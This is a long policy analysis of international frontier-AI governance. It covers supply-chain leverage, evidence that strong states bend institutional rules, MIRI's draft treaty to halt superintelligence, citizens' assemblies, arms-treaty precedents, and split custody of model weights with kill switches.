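Washington is also tying suppliers to itself through Pax Silica, a supply-chain pact it launched in December 2025. Japan and South Korea were among the founders, and the Netherlands joined in June 2026 despite a dispute over export controls on ASML (IO+, *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*, 2026). Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and acknowledges the criticism that the pact is non-binding and centred on the United States (*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*).

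On 15 November the United States and nine of these partners (Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat protecting sensitive technologies as a shared task, to cooperate on enforcement and to set up working groups, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They also backed coordinated efforts against "economic coercion, supply chain disruptions, and non-market policies and practices". South Korea would be causing such a disruption if it withheld memory chips to make the United States keep a promise.

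The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, home to ASML, Zeiss and TSMC, did not sign the declaration. The working groups also fall well short of an enforceable duty to keep shipping, but they give Washington regular meetings in which to settle supply problems before a partner uses one as leverage.

Washington may want more exclusivity than that. In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling partners they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. The immediate target is China's new AI organisation, but Brookings notes that the draft never names China, so the wording could also cover a joint programme among bridge powers. It isn't clear whether the department sent the letter.

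### A lever that wears out

A supplier that cuts off an incumbent also gives it a reason to find another source. American controls on chip sales to China are the best-documented example. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. If the United States were cut off, it would start looking for alternatives from a stronger industrial position than China did.

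China has used its own export controls against the United States. It required export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to American buyers in 2024, and the price of gallium outside China rose sharply. A year later the United States launched Pax Silica, whose stated aim is to reduce "coercive dependencies" (VOA, 2026). Akimitsu's evidence suggests that this can work, because gallium is widespread and its supply is concentrated by where countries chose to build refineries, though new refineries take years to build.

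Replacing ASML or TSMC would probably take much longer than replacing a gallium refinery, so those levers should last through several generations of models. They could still fail the durability test, since Abecassis and colleagues themselves expect hardware to improve faster once frontier systems match human experts. Suppliers therefore have the most power before an incumbent gets such a system, but at that point the incumbent has not yet done anything to justify an embargo.

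### States with no chokepoint

Most excluded states don't make anything that an AI developer would struggle to replace. This is mostly true of minerals too. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 73% of the world's cobalt, but China refines 79% of it, so China holds much of the leverage. Chile mines 23% of the world's copper, but other producers could expand if it withheld supply.

These states do have customers, engineers and cooperation they can withhold. A club needs them to refuse smuggled chips, keep undeclared data centres off their territory and apply its trade bans. If one government refused to cooperate, it could leave a gap in these controls, even if it could never train a frontier model itself. But an incumbent can respond to a single refusal with a bribe or a sanction, so a threat to withhold cooperation becomes serious only if many states make it together.

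Outsiders can also play the incumbents off against each other. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's AI organisation, and each side has a reason to offer it something. That option depends on continued rivalry between Washington and Beijing. If the two agreed on how to run a club, a country like Kazakhstan would have nobody else to turn to.

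## The case that formal checks on strong states are cosmetic

Countries that control no chokepoint and have no rival patron would have to rely on a club's written rules. Sceptics expect those rules to hold in ordinary business and to give way when a strong state cares enough about the outcome. They don't need to assume bad faith, because even a well-meaning government will find it hard to obey a rule that threatens what it values most.

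### Rules for ordinary times

Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that international organisations run on both formal and informal rules. Formal rules, such as voting procedures and written policies, apply in ordinary times, but informal rules let the leading state take control temporarily when it has a lot at stake. Weaker states accept this because the leading state might otherwise leave, and in return they get more formal power than their size would earn them.

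Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power includes votes and vetoes. Structural power comes from having attractive outside options whose use would hurt other states. Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels, for instance by lobbying an organisation's head. A charter can redistribute votes, but the leading state keeps its outside options and its access to key officials.

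Suppose that overriding the rules does state A 10 units of harm each time, mostly through lost trust. Over a decade an organisation takes ten decisions that A dislikes. Obeying would do A 3 units of harm in each of nine cases and 30 in the tenth. A obeys nine and overrides the tenth. An observer would count 90% compliance and might conclude that the rules bind A, although they failed the only time A badly wanted to break them.

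### How the United States steers the IMF

Stone's main evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble on conditions such as limits on borrowing. The United States holds about 17% of the votes, far short of a majority.

Votes matter little at the IMF. The managing director proposes each loan, and the Executive Board, which represents the member states, almost always approves it unanimously and without amendment. A government that wants to change the terms therefore has to persuade the staff before the proposal reaches the Board. Most directors know little at that stage, because they don't see the confidential briefs that set the negotiators' limits. The American director, however, routinely interviews the heads of missions to Latin America before and after they travel. Senior US Treasury officials were also closely involved in the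 negotiations over Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. Stone argues that secrecy and unanimity, which appear to protect the IMF's independence, give Washington informal influence over it.

Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, tested the theory on the 96 countries that took part in IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. He sorted the conditions into 19 categories and counted how many each country had to satisfy at each review. He used American foreign aid to measure how much a borrower mattered to Washington. If the United States simply ran the IMF, its friends should always get easier terms. If Stone was right, they should get easier terms only when they were in enough trouble to ask Washington for help.

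The data fit Stone's prediction. Among vulnerable borrowers with capable governments, a one-standard-deviation rise in American aid cut the scope of IMF conditions by a third. Aid recipients under little financial pressure got no such relief, and some faced broader conditions, though few countries were in that position. Heavy debts and dependence on trade made no difference to the terms for countries without American aid. A borrower's IMF quota, which largely determines its votes, had no detectable effect either.

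Stone's *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance*, written for the IMF's own evaluation office, describes the same pattern at other stages of a loan. IMF rules limited ordinary lending to 300% of a country's quota and set further rules for exceptions. In six crises between 1995 and 2001, member governments set these limits aside and agreed on the sums informally, usually in a conference call among G7 finance officials. The IMF also enforced loan conditions unevenly. Among 26 post-communist countries, those receiving substantial American aid had much shorter suspensions when they missed their targets, while aid from other rich countries had no effect.

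In 2002 the IMF wrote a policy on exceptional loans to bring its practice back within its rules. The Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office findings expose political pressures and over-optimism* (2025) reports that the IMF's own evaluators found in December 2024 that it had applied this policy inconsistently and under political pressure. The Bretton Woods Project campaigns against much of what the IMF does, but here it is relaying the evaluators' findings.

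The evidence has two limits. In most of the six crises, Washington wanted roughly what the other G7 governments and the IMF staff wanted, so there was often little to override. The IMF cases also concern favours for American clients. The IMF did not try to stop the United States from doing something at home in any of them, as a check on a frontier AI programme would have to.

### Closing a trade round by leaving the treaty

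World trade rules restrict what strong states may do at their own borders. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set those rules from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Members made decisions by consensus, so on paper the smallest could block the largest. Richard Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, calls this "organized hypocrisy". He argues that power outside the rules gave stronger members invisible extra weight in the consensus. In his account, members launched rounds of trade talks by bargaining within the rules, but used power to conclude them and make binding law.

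Bargaining weight in GATT came mostly from market size, since a country with a large market can threaten to close it. According to Steinberg's *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (2009), the United States accounted for about 65% of the members' combined GDP in GATT's early years. By 1973 its share had fallen below 40%, and the European Community's had passed 20%. From then on the two settled matters between themselves, often brought in Canada and Japan, and presented the result to the other members as final.

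In the Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994, Washington and Brussels wanted new agreements on matters such as services and intellectual property. Most developing countries had previously rejected several of the proposed agreements, and GATT's formal rules protected them. An amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members and bound only those that accepted it, although the others could invite a holdout to withdraw from GATT. Changing the most-favoured-nation rule, which gives every member the best tariff offered to any of them, required unanimity.

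The United States and the European Community got round all of this by agreeing to leave the old GATT and sign a new one. The new treaty had the same substance but was legally separate, so their old promise of equal tariff treatment would lapse, and they would renew it only for countries that accepted the entire package. Any country that rejected one agreement would lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. Negotiators called this "the power play", and it succeeded in getting countries to accept the whole package.

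Steinberg dates the decision to 1991, but the threat to leave GATT was older. Raghavan's *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform* (1990), a hostile but detailed report from Geneva, describes American and European papers that already contained it. The European paper advised against leaving straight away but kept the idea in reserve to be "used as a leverage". In 1988 India had put on record that the talks on goods and services had no legal link. The Europeans did not object at the time, but India's statement gave no country any protection.

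The developing countries could block amendments to GATT, but they could not stop the strongest members from leaving and taking access to their markets with them.

### The power to go ahead without others

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber develops a general theory of this kind of move, which he calls go-it-alone power. Some states set up an institution that suits them, which removes the status quo for the others. The others then join because staying out has become worse, even though they would have preferred that the institution never existed. One of his main cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. He argues that Mexico would rather have kept the old arrangements, but the 1988 trade agreement between the United States and Canada had already removed that choice.

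An AI club could get most countries to sign an agreement that leaves them worse off. Suppose a country's position today is worth 30 to it. The United States and China then form a club and cut off AI trade with countries that refuse to abstain from frontier development. Refusing is now worth 10 and abstaining 20, so the country signs and ends up 10 worse off than before. Forethought's plan, which ends all AI-related trade with states not in good standing, would give countries a similar choice. A long list of signatories would therefore be poor evidence that the excluded states found the club's checks adequate.

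Gruber's argument is hard to test because it depends on what governments would have preferred under conditions that no longer exist. A government that has signed an unpopular treaty also has a reason to claim it had no choice.

### A court that ran out of judges

The WTO had one check that produced rulings against strong states. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. The WTO reversed the default, so a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Losers could appeal to a standing court of seven judges, the Appellate Body. In November 2003 it ruled against American tariffs on steel. The European Union was ready to retaliate, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks.

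Stone's theory helps to explain why a court was harder to influence than the IMF. Judges have to justify their decisions by legal reasoning, and a government that openly pressures them looks illegitimate. The United States instead used the appointments process, in which members chose judges by consensus and any one of them could keep a seat empty. In 2016 the Obama administration refused to support a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, because, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2019), it disagreed with his judgments in four disputes involving the United States. The first Trump administration then blocked all appointments. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, two short of the number needed to hear an appeal.

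The Biden administration continued to block appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. A country that loses a dispute can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to that body, which can no longer hear cases. The United States has in effect restored the veto that losing countries had under GATT, for every member and without amending the treaty. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute for appeals in 2020, but it binds only those that join, and the United States has not.

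This case is the sceptics' best evidence on durability. The Appellate Body did reasonably well on the other tests for years, because outsiders could use it without American consent and states that defied it faced consequences. It failed because a vacant seat stayed empty until the members agreed to fill it. If the treaty had kept each judge in office until the members agreed on a successor, the United States would have had to defy the Appellate Body openly or leave the WTO.

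### Leaving altogether

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them connected to the UN. The list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN's 1992 climate convention, to which the US Senate had consented. The convention lets any party leave on a year's notice and sets no penalty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, responded that the United States still had a legal duty to pay its share of the UN budget.

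Two weeks later the United States completed its departure from the World Health Organization, which Trump had ordered a year earlier. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave, provided the country first paid what it owed for the year. The United States left owing roughly $260 million in dues.

Trump's list omitted the IMF and the UN Security Council, where the United States can block major decisions. That fits Stone's claim that a leading state stays where it has control. But most of the 66 bodies on the list do research, give advice or coordinate programmes, and demanded little of Washington. Leaving them is weak evidence that Washington would leave a treaty that also restrained China, because leaving that treaty would free China too.

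### What overriding the rules costs

Stone himself gives the first reply to the strong version of the sceptical view. By his account, American interference in a string of crises damaged the IMF's standing with its borrowers, and many built up their own reserves so that they would never need it again. By 2008 the IMF, which relies on interest from its loans for income, had almost no borrowers and planned to cut its payroll by 15%, and Washington had lost a convenient channel of influence. That loss came years after the favours, and it didn't last, because the members agreed to triple the IMF's resources in 2009, after the global financial crisis.

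Designers can make a state lose more by overriding a decision. Stone recommends publishing the IMF's internal documents once they are no longer in use, arguing that publicity best protects an institution's independence. In the example of the ten decisions, state A overrides the tenth because it loses only 10 by doing so. If exposure and retaliation raised that loss above 30, it would obey.

Weaker states also gain from the rules most of the time. Stone found that the IMF did not exploit the most desperate borrowers, and that it usually set conditions without American interference. Suppose that a weak state gains 3 from each of the nine decisions that A obeys and loses 15 from the one that A overrides. It is still 12 ahead, which is a good reason to join. Developing countries seem to have reached a similar view of the WTO's Appellate Body. Stone notes that they resisted creating the WTO's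 legal procedure because they expected to lose cases. By 2009, according to Steinberg, they were uniting to block proposals that would have reduced the Appellate Body's independence.

This reply is much weaker for frontier AI. Averaging over ten decisions makes sense when no single decision is decisive and more will follow. If A overrides the tenth to finish a system that lets it dominate the others, the weak state might lose 100, far more than it gained from the earlier decisions.

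Steinberg's later work gives outsiders a little more hope. He argues that Washington and Brussels cannot repeat the power play because they have since signed many separate trade deals that promise equal treatment. If they left the WTO, their partners would keep their access. Developing countries have also learned to bargain over many issues as a package, which makes it harder to buy off coalition members one at a time. Since 1995 they have vetoed a range of American and European proposals, but they could not compel anything in return, and the result was stalemate. States excluded from the AI club could also use separate treaties. If each had its own treaty guaranteeing access to AI services, an incumbent that left the club would not automatically end that access.

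### Evidence from treaties that strong states accepted

States obey most of their treaties, which led some scholars to conclude that treaties don't need strong enforcement. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out that states may obey because they choose treaties that require little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger penalties.

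On this reasoning, a dominant state's good record inside Intelsat or the WTO may owe a lot to the state having chosen the obligations. But the same selection can mislead sceptics. Strong states rarely accept severe penalties, so they have seldom faced a strong check, and the failure of weak checks doesn't prove that a strong one would fail. Scholars also study crises and open disputes, where the rules are under most strain, so they can miss cases in which a government dropped a plan because its lawyers expected to lose.

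### What the sceptics should predict for an AI club

Stone expects more informal control where power is more unequal and the leading state's interests change more sharply. Frontier AI looks extreme on both counts. The sceptical view therefore predicts that the incumbents will comply for several years, while the limits on model capability are higher than anything they want to build, and that this compliance will not show that the limits can constrain them.

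The drafting of the agreement would give an earlier sign. The United States accepted WTO rulings that took effect by default, but it kept a veto over the appointment of judges. Sceptics should expect any incumbent to insist on similar safeguards, such as control over appointments or budgets, or the right to leave at short notice. If Washington or Beijing gave up all of these, that would be evidence against the sceptics' view, but not conclusive evidence, since the incumbent could still defy the body later.

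The strongest test of the sceptics' view would be a council or court ordering an incumbent to stop a training run that it thought it needed to stay ahead of a rival. Sceptics should predict that within a year the incumbent will have won an exemption, disabled the body, left the agreement or carried on with the run. They would have to specify in advance which interests count as vital. Otherwise they could dismiss any compliance by saying the stakes must have been low, as they can with Bush's retreat on steel tariffs.

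The sceptics' prediction would fail if an incumbent publicly opposed the order, had the chips and engineers to continue the run, and still kept it switched off for more than a year because of the club's own procedures. If the incumbent stopped because the Netherlands and Taiwan had suspended shipments on their own initiative, that would support the case for checks that outsiders control, but the sceptics could still be right about the treaty.

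## The case for one rule that applies to every state

If no procedure will restrain a strong state when the stakes are highest, it may be a mistake to give any state a protected lead, however many checks come with it. The alternative is a single prohibition or threshold that applies equally to every state, including the United States and China.

In the deal between A and B, A eventually stood to gain 30 by breaking its promise because only A kept building. If both stop, neither pulls ahead under the agreement. Suppose a halt is worth 45 to each, slightly less than the 50 in the earlier deal because both give up some benefits of better AI, and returning to the race is still worth 40. A would then lose 5 by breaking the halt, whether in the first year or three years later.

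B would also have less to collect from A, because there would be no new frontier profits to share and no frontier models to demand access to. Much of a club's machinery for sharing benefits would therefore be unnecessary. Breaches would be easier to recognise, because a ban would prohibit any huge training run, whereas inspectors in a club have to judge whether an incumbent's run is the permitted kind.

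The calculation changes if A can restart in secret while B complies, because A might then gain far more than 40. A ban also requires more of the leading states than a club does, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that deeper treaties need stronger penalties. So although a ban needs fewer kinds of check than a club, those checks must work against governments with more reason to evade them.

### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

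The fullest version of an equal rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid every party from developing AI that is much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

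Nobody can say in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so the draft limits the scale of training. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal everywhere, including in the United States and China. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Leading companies had already exceeded the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the draft's count, 50 to 100 models were above the ceiling by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

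Within 120 days, each party would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, into a declared and monitored site. Cheating on smaller clusters would then be slow, because 16 H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

Better algorithms would erode these limits. The authors use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and dangerous training would fall below the monitored range. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, but allows narrow work on medicine, materials and similar uses.

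An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement and could admit other members later. It would act only by consensus. It would appoint and could dismiss the head of a technical body, and either member could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency the head could change the limits alone, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

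The United States and China would also lead the verification. American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to consent in writing to any run above 10²² FLOP, wherever it took place. Both governments would receive everything the technical body learned, and each would continue gathering its own intelligence.

Washington and Beijing would have to give up frontier development and let each other's inspectors see their data centres, training code and data. The authors concede that the United States would lose its technological lead and that inspections might leak secrets. They expect the halt to last as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, possibly decades.

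### Thresholds with conditions

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a milder rule. Developers using more than a set amount of training compute would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Otherwise, frontier development could continue, with every developer facing the same conditions.

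Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals of this kind and found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes the lowest. Sixteen H100s would pass it in about 18 hours, so it would cover university laboratories in many countries, while a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover mostly a few large companies. A single threshold could therefore constrain very different states depending on where negotiators set it.

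The burden of proof matters as much as the number. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to show that a model is safe, while the researcher Luca Righetti recommends tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous. Under Miotti and Wasil's rule, a project stops if its safety is in doubt, so outsiders need only the power to block it. If regulators have to prove danger, outsiders need the power to compel, and the tests are still poor. Britain's institute says evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

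The network would also be less equal than the rule, because most states have no institute. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China.

Support for an outright ban grew in 2026. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Support for a pause does not imply support for a treaty that admits Chinese inspectors to American data centres, which would be much harder to sell.

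### A citizens' assembly as witness

All these plans leave the decisions to governments or their agencies. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary people to make some of these decisions through citizens' assemblies. Members are drawn by lottery to resemble the population, then hear evidence and deliberate. She made an early case for this with Sorota and Tang in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI* (2023).

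*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes an assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, and each can leave to catch a hare instead. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will settle for a hare. On this view, countries need assurance more than coercion. They need verification and a witness that all sides believe. Evaluators hired by the companies cannot reassure a rival government.

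Whether this would work depends on the payoffs. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 50 to each country, racing is worth 30 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will too, and a trusted witness could raise that estimate. But if racing against a rival that slows down is worth 80, a country does better by racing even when it is certain that its rival will slow down. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown, but a leader who expects the winner to take everything would think it is worth more.

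Landemore gave a fuller design a month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. The AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, which could produce a draft statement of principles within months. Participants would then debate it online with one another. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that the UN would convene, and this could amend or replace the draft. There are small precedents. Meta held online deliberations with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022, and by early 2025 organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject, according to Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*

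The first stage is hard to reconcile with independence from the companies, since they would own the channel and the models that summarise the answers. Landemore accepts that those models have their own biases and that the early draft would have limited legitimacy. She compares the final text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for violating. She also suggests that states that refuse to take part could lose access to joint research, compute or chips. The United States already has most of these and other states need them, so the threat would have the least effect on the strongest state.

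### What equality changed in arms treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has two tiers of members, while the conventions on biological and chemical weapons ban those weapons for every member. The three treaties have almost the same number of members, but their holdouts differ.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
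| Who may keep the weapons | Five states | Nobody | Nobody |
| Parties | 191 | Nearly 190 | 193 |
| India and Pakistan | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Israel | Outside | Outside | Signed, never ratified |
| International inspections | Compulsory only for states without the weapons | None | All parties |

India has long rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. But it joined the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons, which apply the same rules to every member, and it finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2009. This is the best evidence that equal rules can win over a state that refuses second-class status. Israel is not a party to any of the three treaties, which shows that a state with urgent security fears may stay out of an equal treaty as well. Egypt has refused to join the chemical convention while Israel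 stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so resentment over one treaty can keep a state out of another.

Applying one rule to every state also changed what members complain about. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed, although Article VI obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. In 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Disputes under the Chemical Weapons Convention are mostly about particular breaches. Its members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, and in 2023 they did not re-elect Russia to the Executive Council.

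The record on compliance is mixed. The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention, then ran a vast secret weapons programme that violated it, and the convention had no inspectors to find it. A state can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action there. The Chemical Weapons Convention did much better. Its inspectors confirmed in 2023 that all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, had been destroyed. The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of 2012, however, and faced few consequences.

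Much of this success may reflect what the strong states already wanted. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the international ban, and Congress ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the chemical convention opened for signature. The strong states accepted equal rules for weapons they could do without, but not for nuclear weapons, which they relied on. If governments come to see frontier AI as they see nuclear weapons, the chemical convention will be a poor guide to what they would sign.

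### The same few states as gatekeepers

MIRI's ban would apply to everyone equally but would not give everyone equal power to run it. A Brazilian hospital group that wanted to train a medical model with 10²³ FLOP would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors, while no Brazilian would have a say over an American project. An urgent inspection of a suspect site would need the Council's consensus, so the United States could veto one on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

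The draft also lets any party take "Protective Actions", including cyber attacks and air strikes, against a state that is racing towards superintelligence. In practice, only a few states could disable an American or Chinese data centre. The Council would then judge whether an attack was justified, and an attacker on the Council could veto a finding against itself.

MIRI also recommends pressuring non-members through import bans on their AI services, denial of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage, though it would offer smaller countries technical help and access to supervised computing clusters. A state could therefore be subject to the rule without having accepted it.

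The proposal's defense is that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that the Council could grow. David Abecassis, a coauthor, presents the arrangement as a defensive alliance and points to former enemies who united against an urgent common threat. That comparison helps explain why weaker allies might accept unequal command, but wartime alliances often break up once the threat recedes or their members no longer agree on what it is.

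Neither gatekeeper could raise the ceiling alone, so it would stay where it was if the two disagreed. But the technical body could exempt particular projects, and two governments that exempted each other's favourites would in effect have recreated the club. Putting exemptions to a wider vote would help. A citizens' assembly could also set limits on emergency action in advance and later review whether officials had respected them, as *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests, but the assembly would have no power to enforce its verdict.

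### Agreeing to stop, and where to stop

Neither government has shown any wish to halt, and each fears that restraint would give the other an advantage. MIRI researchers wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and they kept that sentence in the July 2026 conference version. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as leaders come to understand the danger.

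The proposed ban does offer each power a verified halt by its main rival, which most checks on a club do not. Both governments would also resist strong outside checks on a club, so their refusal of a ban doesn't by itself show that a club is more feasible. But a club could begin with light rules that suit them both, while a ban would require them to change course immediately.

A single rule would also preserve the advantages some countries start with. The United States would start with far more computing power than any other country, and under MIRI's draft it could keep running its existing models on its chips. Such a freeze can cause resentment, as it did in Japan after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. MIRI's limits would not openly rank countries, and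 the shared computing clusters it promises would narrow the gap in use a little. A halt would at least stop the gap in capability from widening.

Delay makes this problem worse, because the halt would leave the leading countries with whatever their companies had built by then. MIRI's researchers concede that if a model capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, limits on training won't be enough and governments will have to control who may run it. The model's owner would probably be American or Chinese, and the other states would again need some way to restrain an incumbent.

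## Splitting custody of computing power and model weights

A government that holds an entire dangerous model can use it whenever it likes. Multi-key custody would prevent this by requiring several parties to act together to unlock or run the model. The split weights and kill switches in Forethought's plan are one version, and other researchers want to build shared control into the chips themselves.

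### How to split a key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, which is a number, can read it. The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, but the key is short, so it is easier to divide the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this called secret sharing. It gives each holder a share, and any large enough group of holders can rebuild the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. Cutting the key into pieces would work less well, because each holder would know part of it from the start and losing one piece could lock the file forever.

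Suppose the key is 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer draws a straight line that starts at 5 and has a random slope, say 3, so its height at point x is 5 + 3x. The arithmetic wraps round at 11, as a clock does at 12, so 11 counts as 0 and 14 as 3. Each person gets the height at one point: the first gets 8 (at x = 1), the second gets 0 (at x = 2), and the third gets 3 (at x = 3). The dealer then destroys the original key.

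Any two people can now work back to the start of the line:

- The first and second see the line go from 8 to 0 in one step. That is a change of −8, which counts as 3. One step back from 8 is 5.
- The first and third see it go from 8 to 3 in two steps. That is a change of −5, which counts as 6, or 3 per step. One step back from 8 is again 5.
- The second and third see it go from 0 to 3 in one step. Two steps back from 0 is −6, which counts as 5.

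One person cannot work out the key alone. The holder of the 8 can draw a line to that point from every possible key between 0 and 10, so all eleven remain equally likely, no matter how much computing power the holder has. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. Two points determine a line and three determine a parabola, so a group in which any six members may open the file would use a curve determined by six points.

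### Six founders out of nine

Forethought proposes requiring two-thirds of the nine founding countries, or six, to decrypt the model weights, so any four could block decryption. The United States would have no veto, because 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude it. The five members of the Five Eyes partnership would need the support of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea, and those four could together block decryption.

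The plan's voting rules would let Washington veto a release of the weights, but six other founders would have enough shares to decrypt them without Washington.

American negotiators would probably object, but a small change would satisfy them. The dealer could write 5 as 9 + 7, since 16 counts as 5. The United States would receive the 9, and the other eight founders would split the 7 so that any five of them could rebuild it. Opening the file would still take six founders, but one would have to be the United States. Any four allies could still block it, but the allies would lose any way to reach the weights if Washington shut them out.

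Excluded states hold no shares in either version, so they would depend on four founders caring enough about their interests to refuse. The founders' own protection is also tentative, because Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible", and the draft treaty attached to its plan mentions neither the split weights nor the switches.

### What split keys cannot reach

A split key protects the model weights only while they are in storage. The project has to decrypt them to run the model, and a busy service would need them decrypted all day. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. If the US government took over those buildings while the model was running, the split key would not protect the weights there, because the other founders would already have consented to decrypting them when they agreed to load the model.

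Confidential computing narrows this gap by keeping data encrypted until it is inside a protected processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that the versions on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. The weights also have to exist in usable form during training, on machines that some company runs, so that company's security matters as much as the cryptography. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

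An incumbent could also train a replacement model. If a training run takes the whole project four months, the American half of the machines would need eight. If better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, the estimate MIRI uses in its draft treaty, a year later the American half could repeat the run in under three months. Using private American data centres as well would shorten that further. On these assumptions, splitting the weights gives the other founders some extra months, which helps if they use the time to cut off chip supplies.

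Splitting custody of computing power and model weights does not control what the staff know. Forethought suggests contracting model development to a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the first two American and the third American-owned. The company's engineers would remember how they had built the model, regardless of who held the keys.

### A switch for every founder

Four founders can keep a stored model locked by withholding their keys, but they need the kill switches to stop one that is already running. If each founder can shut down the data centres alone, which is the simplest reading of the plan, a government that seized the project would have to win over all eight other founders or disable the switches.

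Letting any one founder shut down everyone's work also invites abuse. A founder could threaten a shutdown in a quarrel over tariffs, or a nervous one could order it by mistake. If each of the nine independently has a 2% chance per year of using the switch without good cause, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If a shutdown required two founders, the chance of an unjustified one would fall to about 1.3%.

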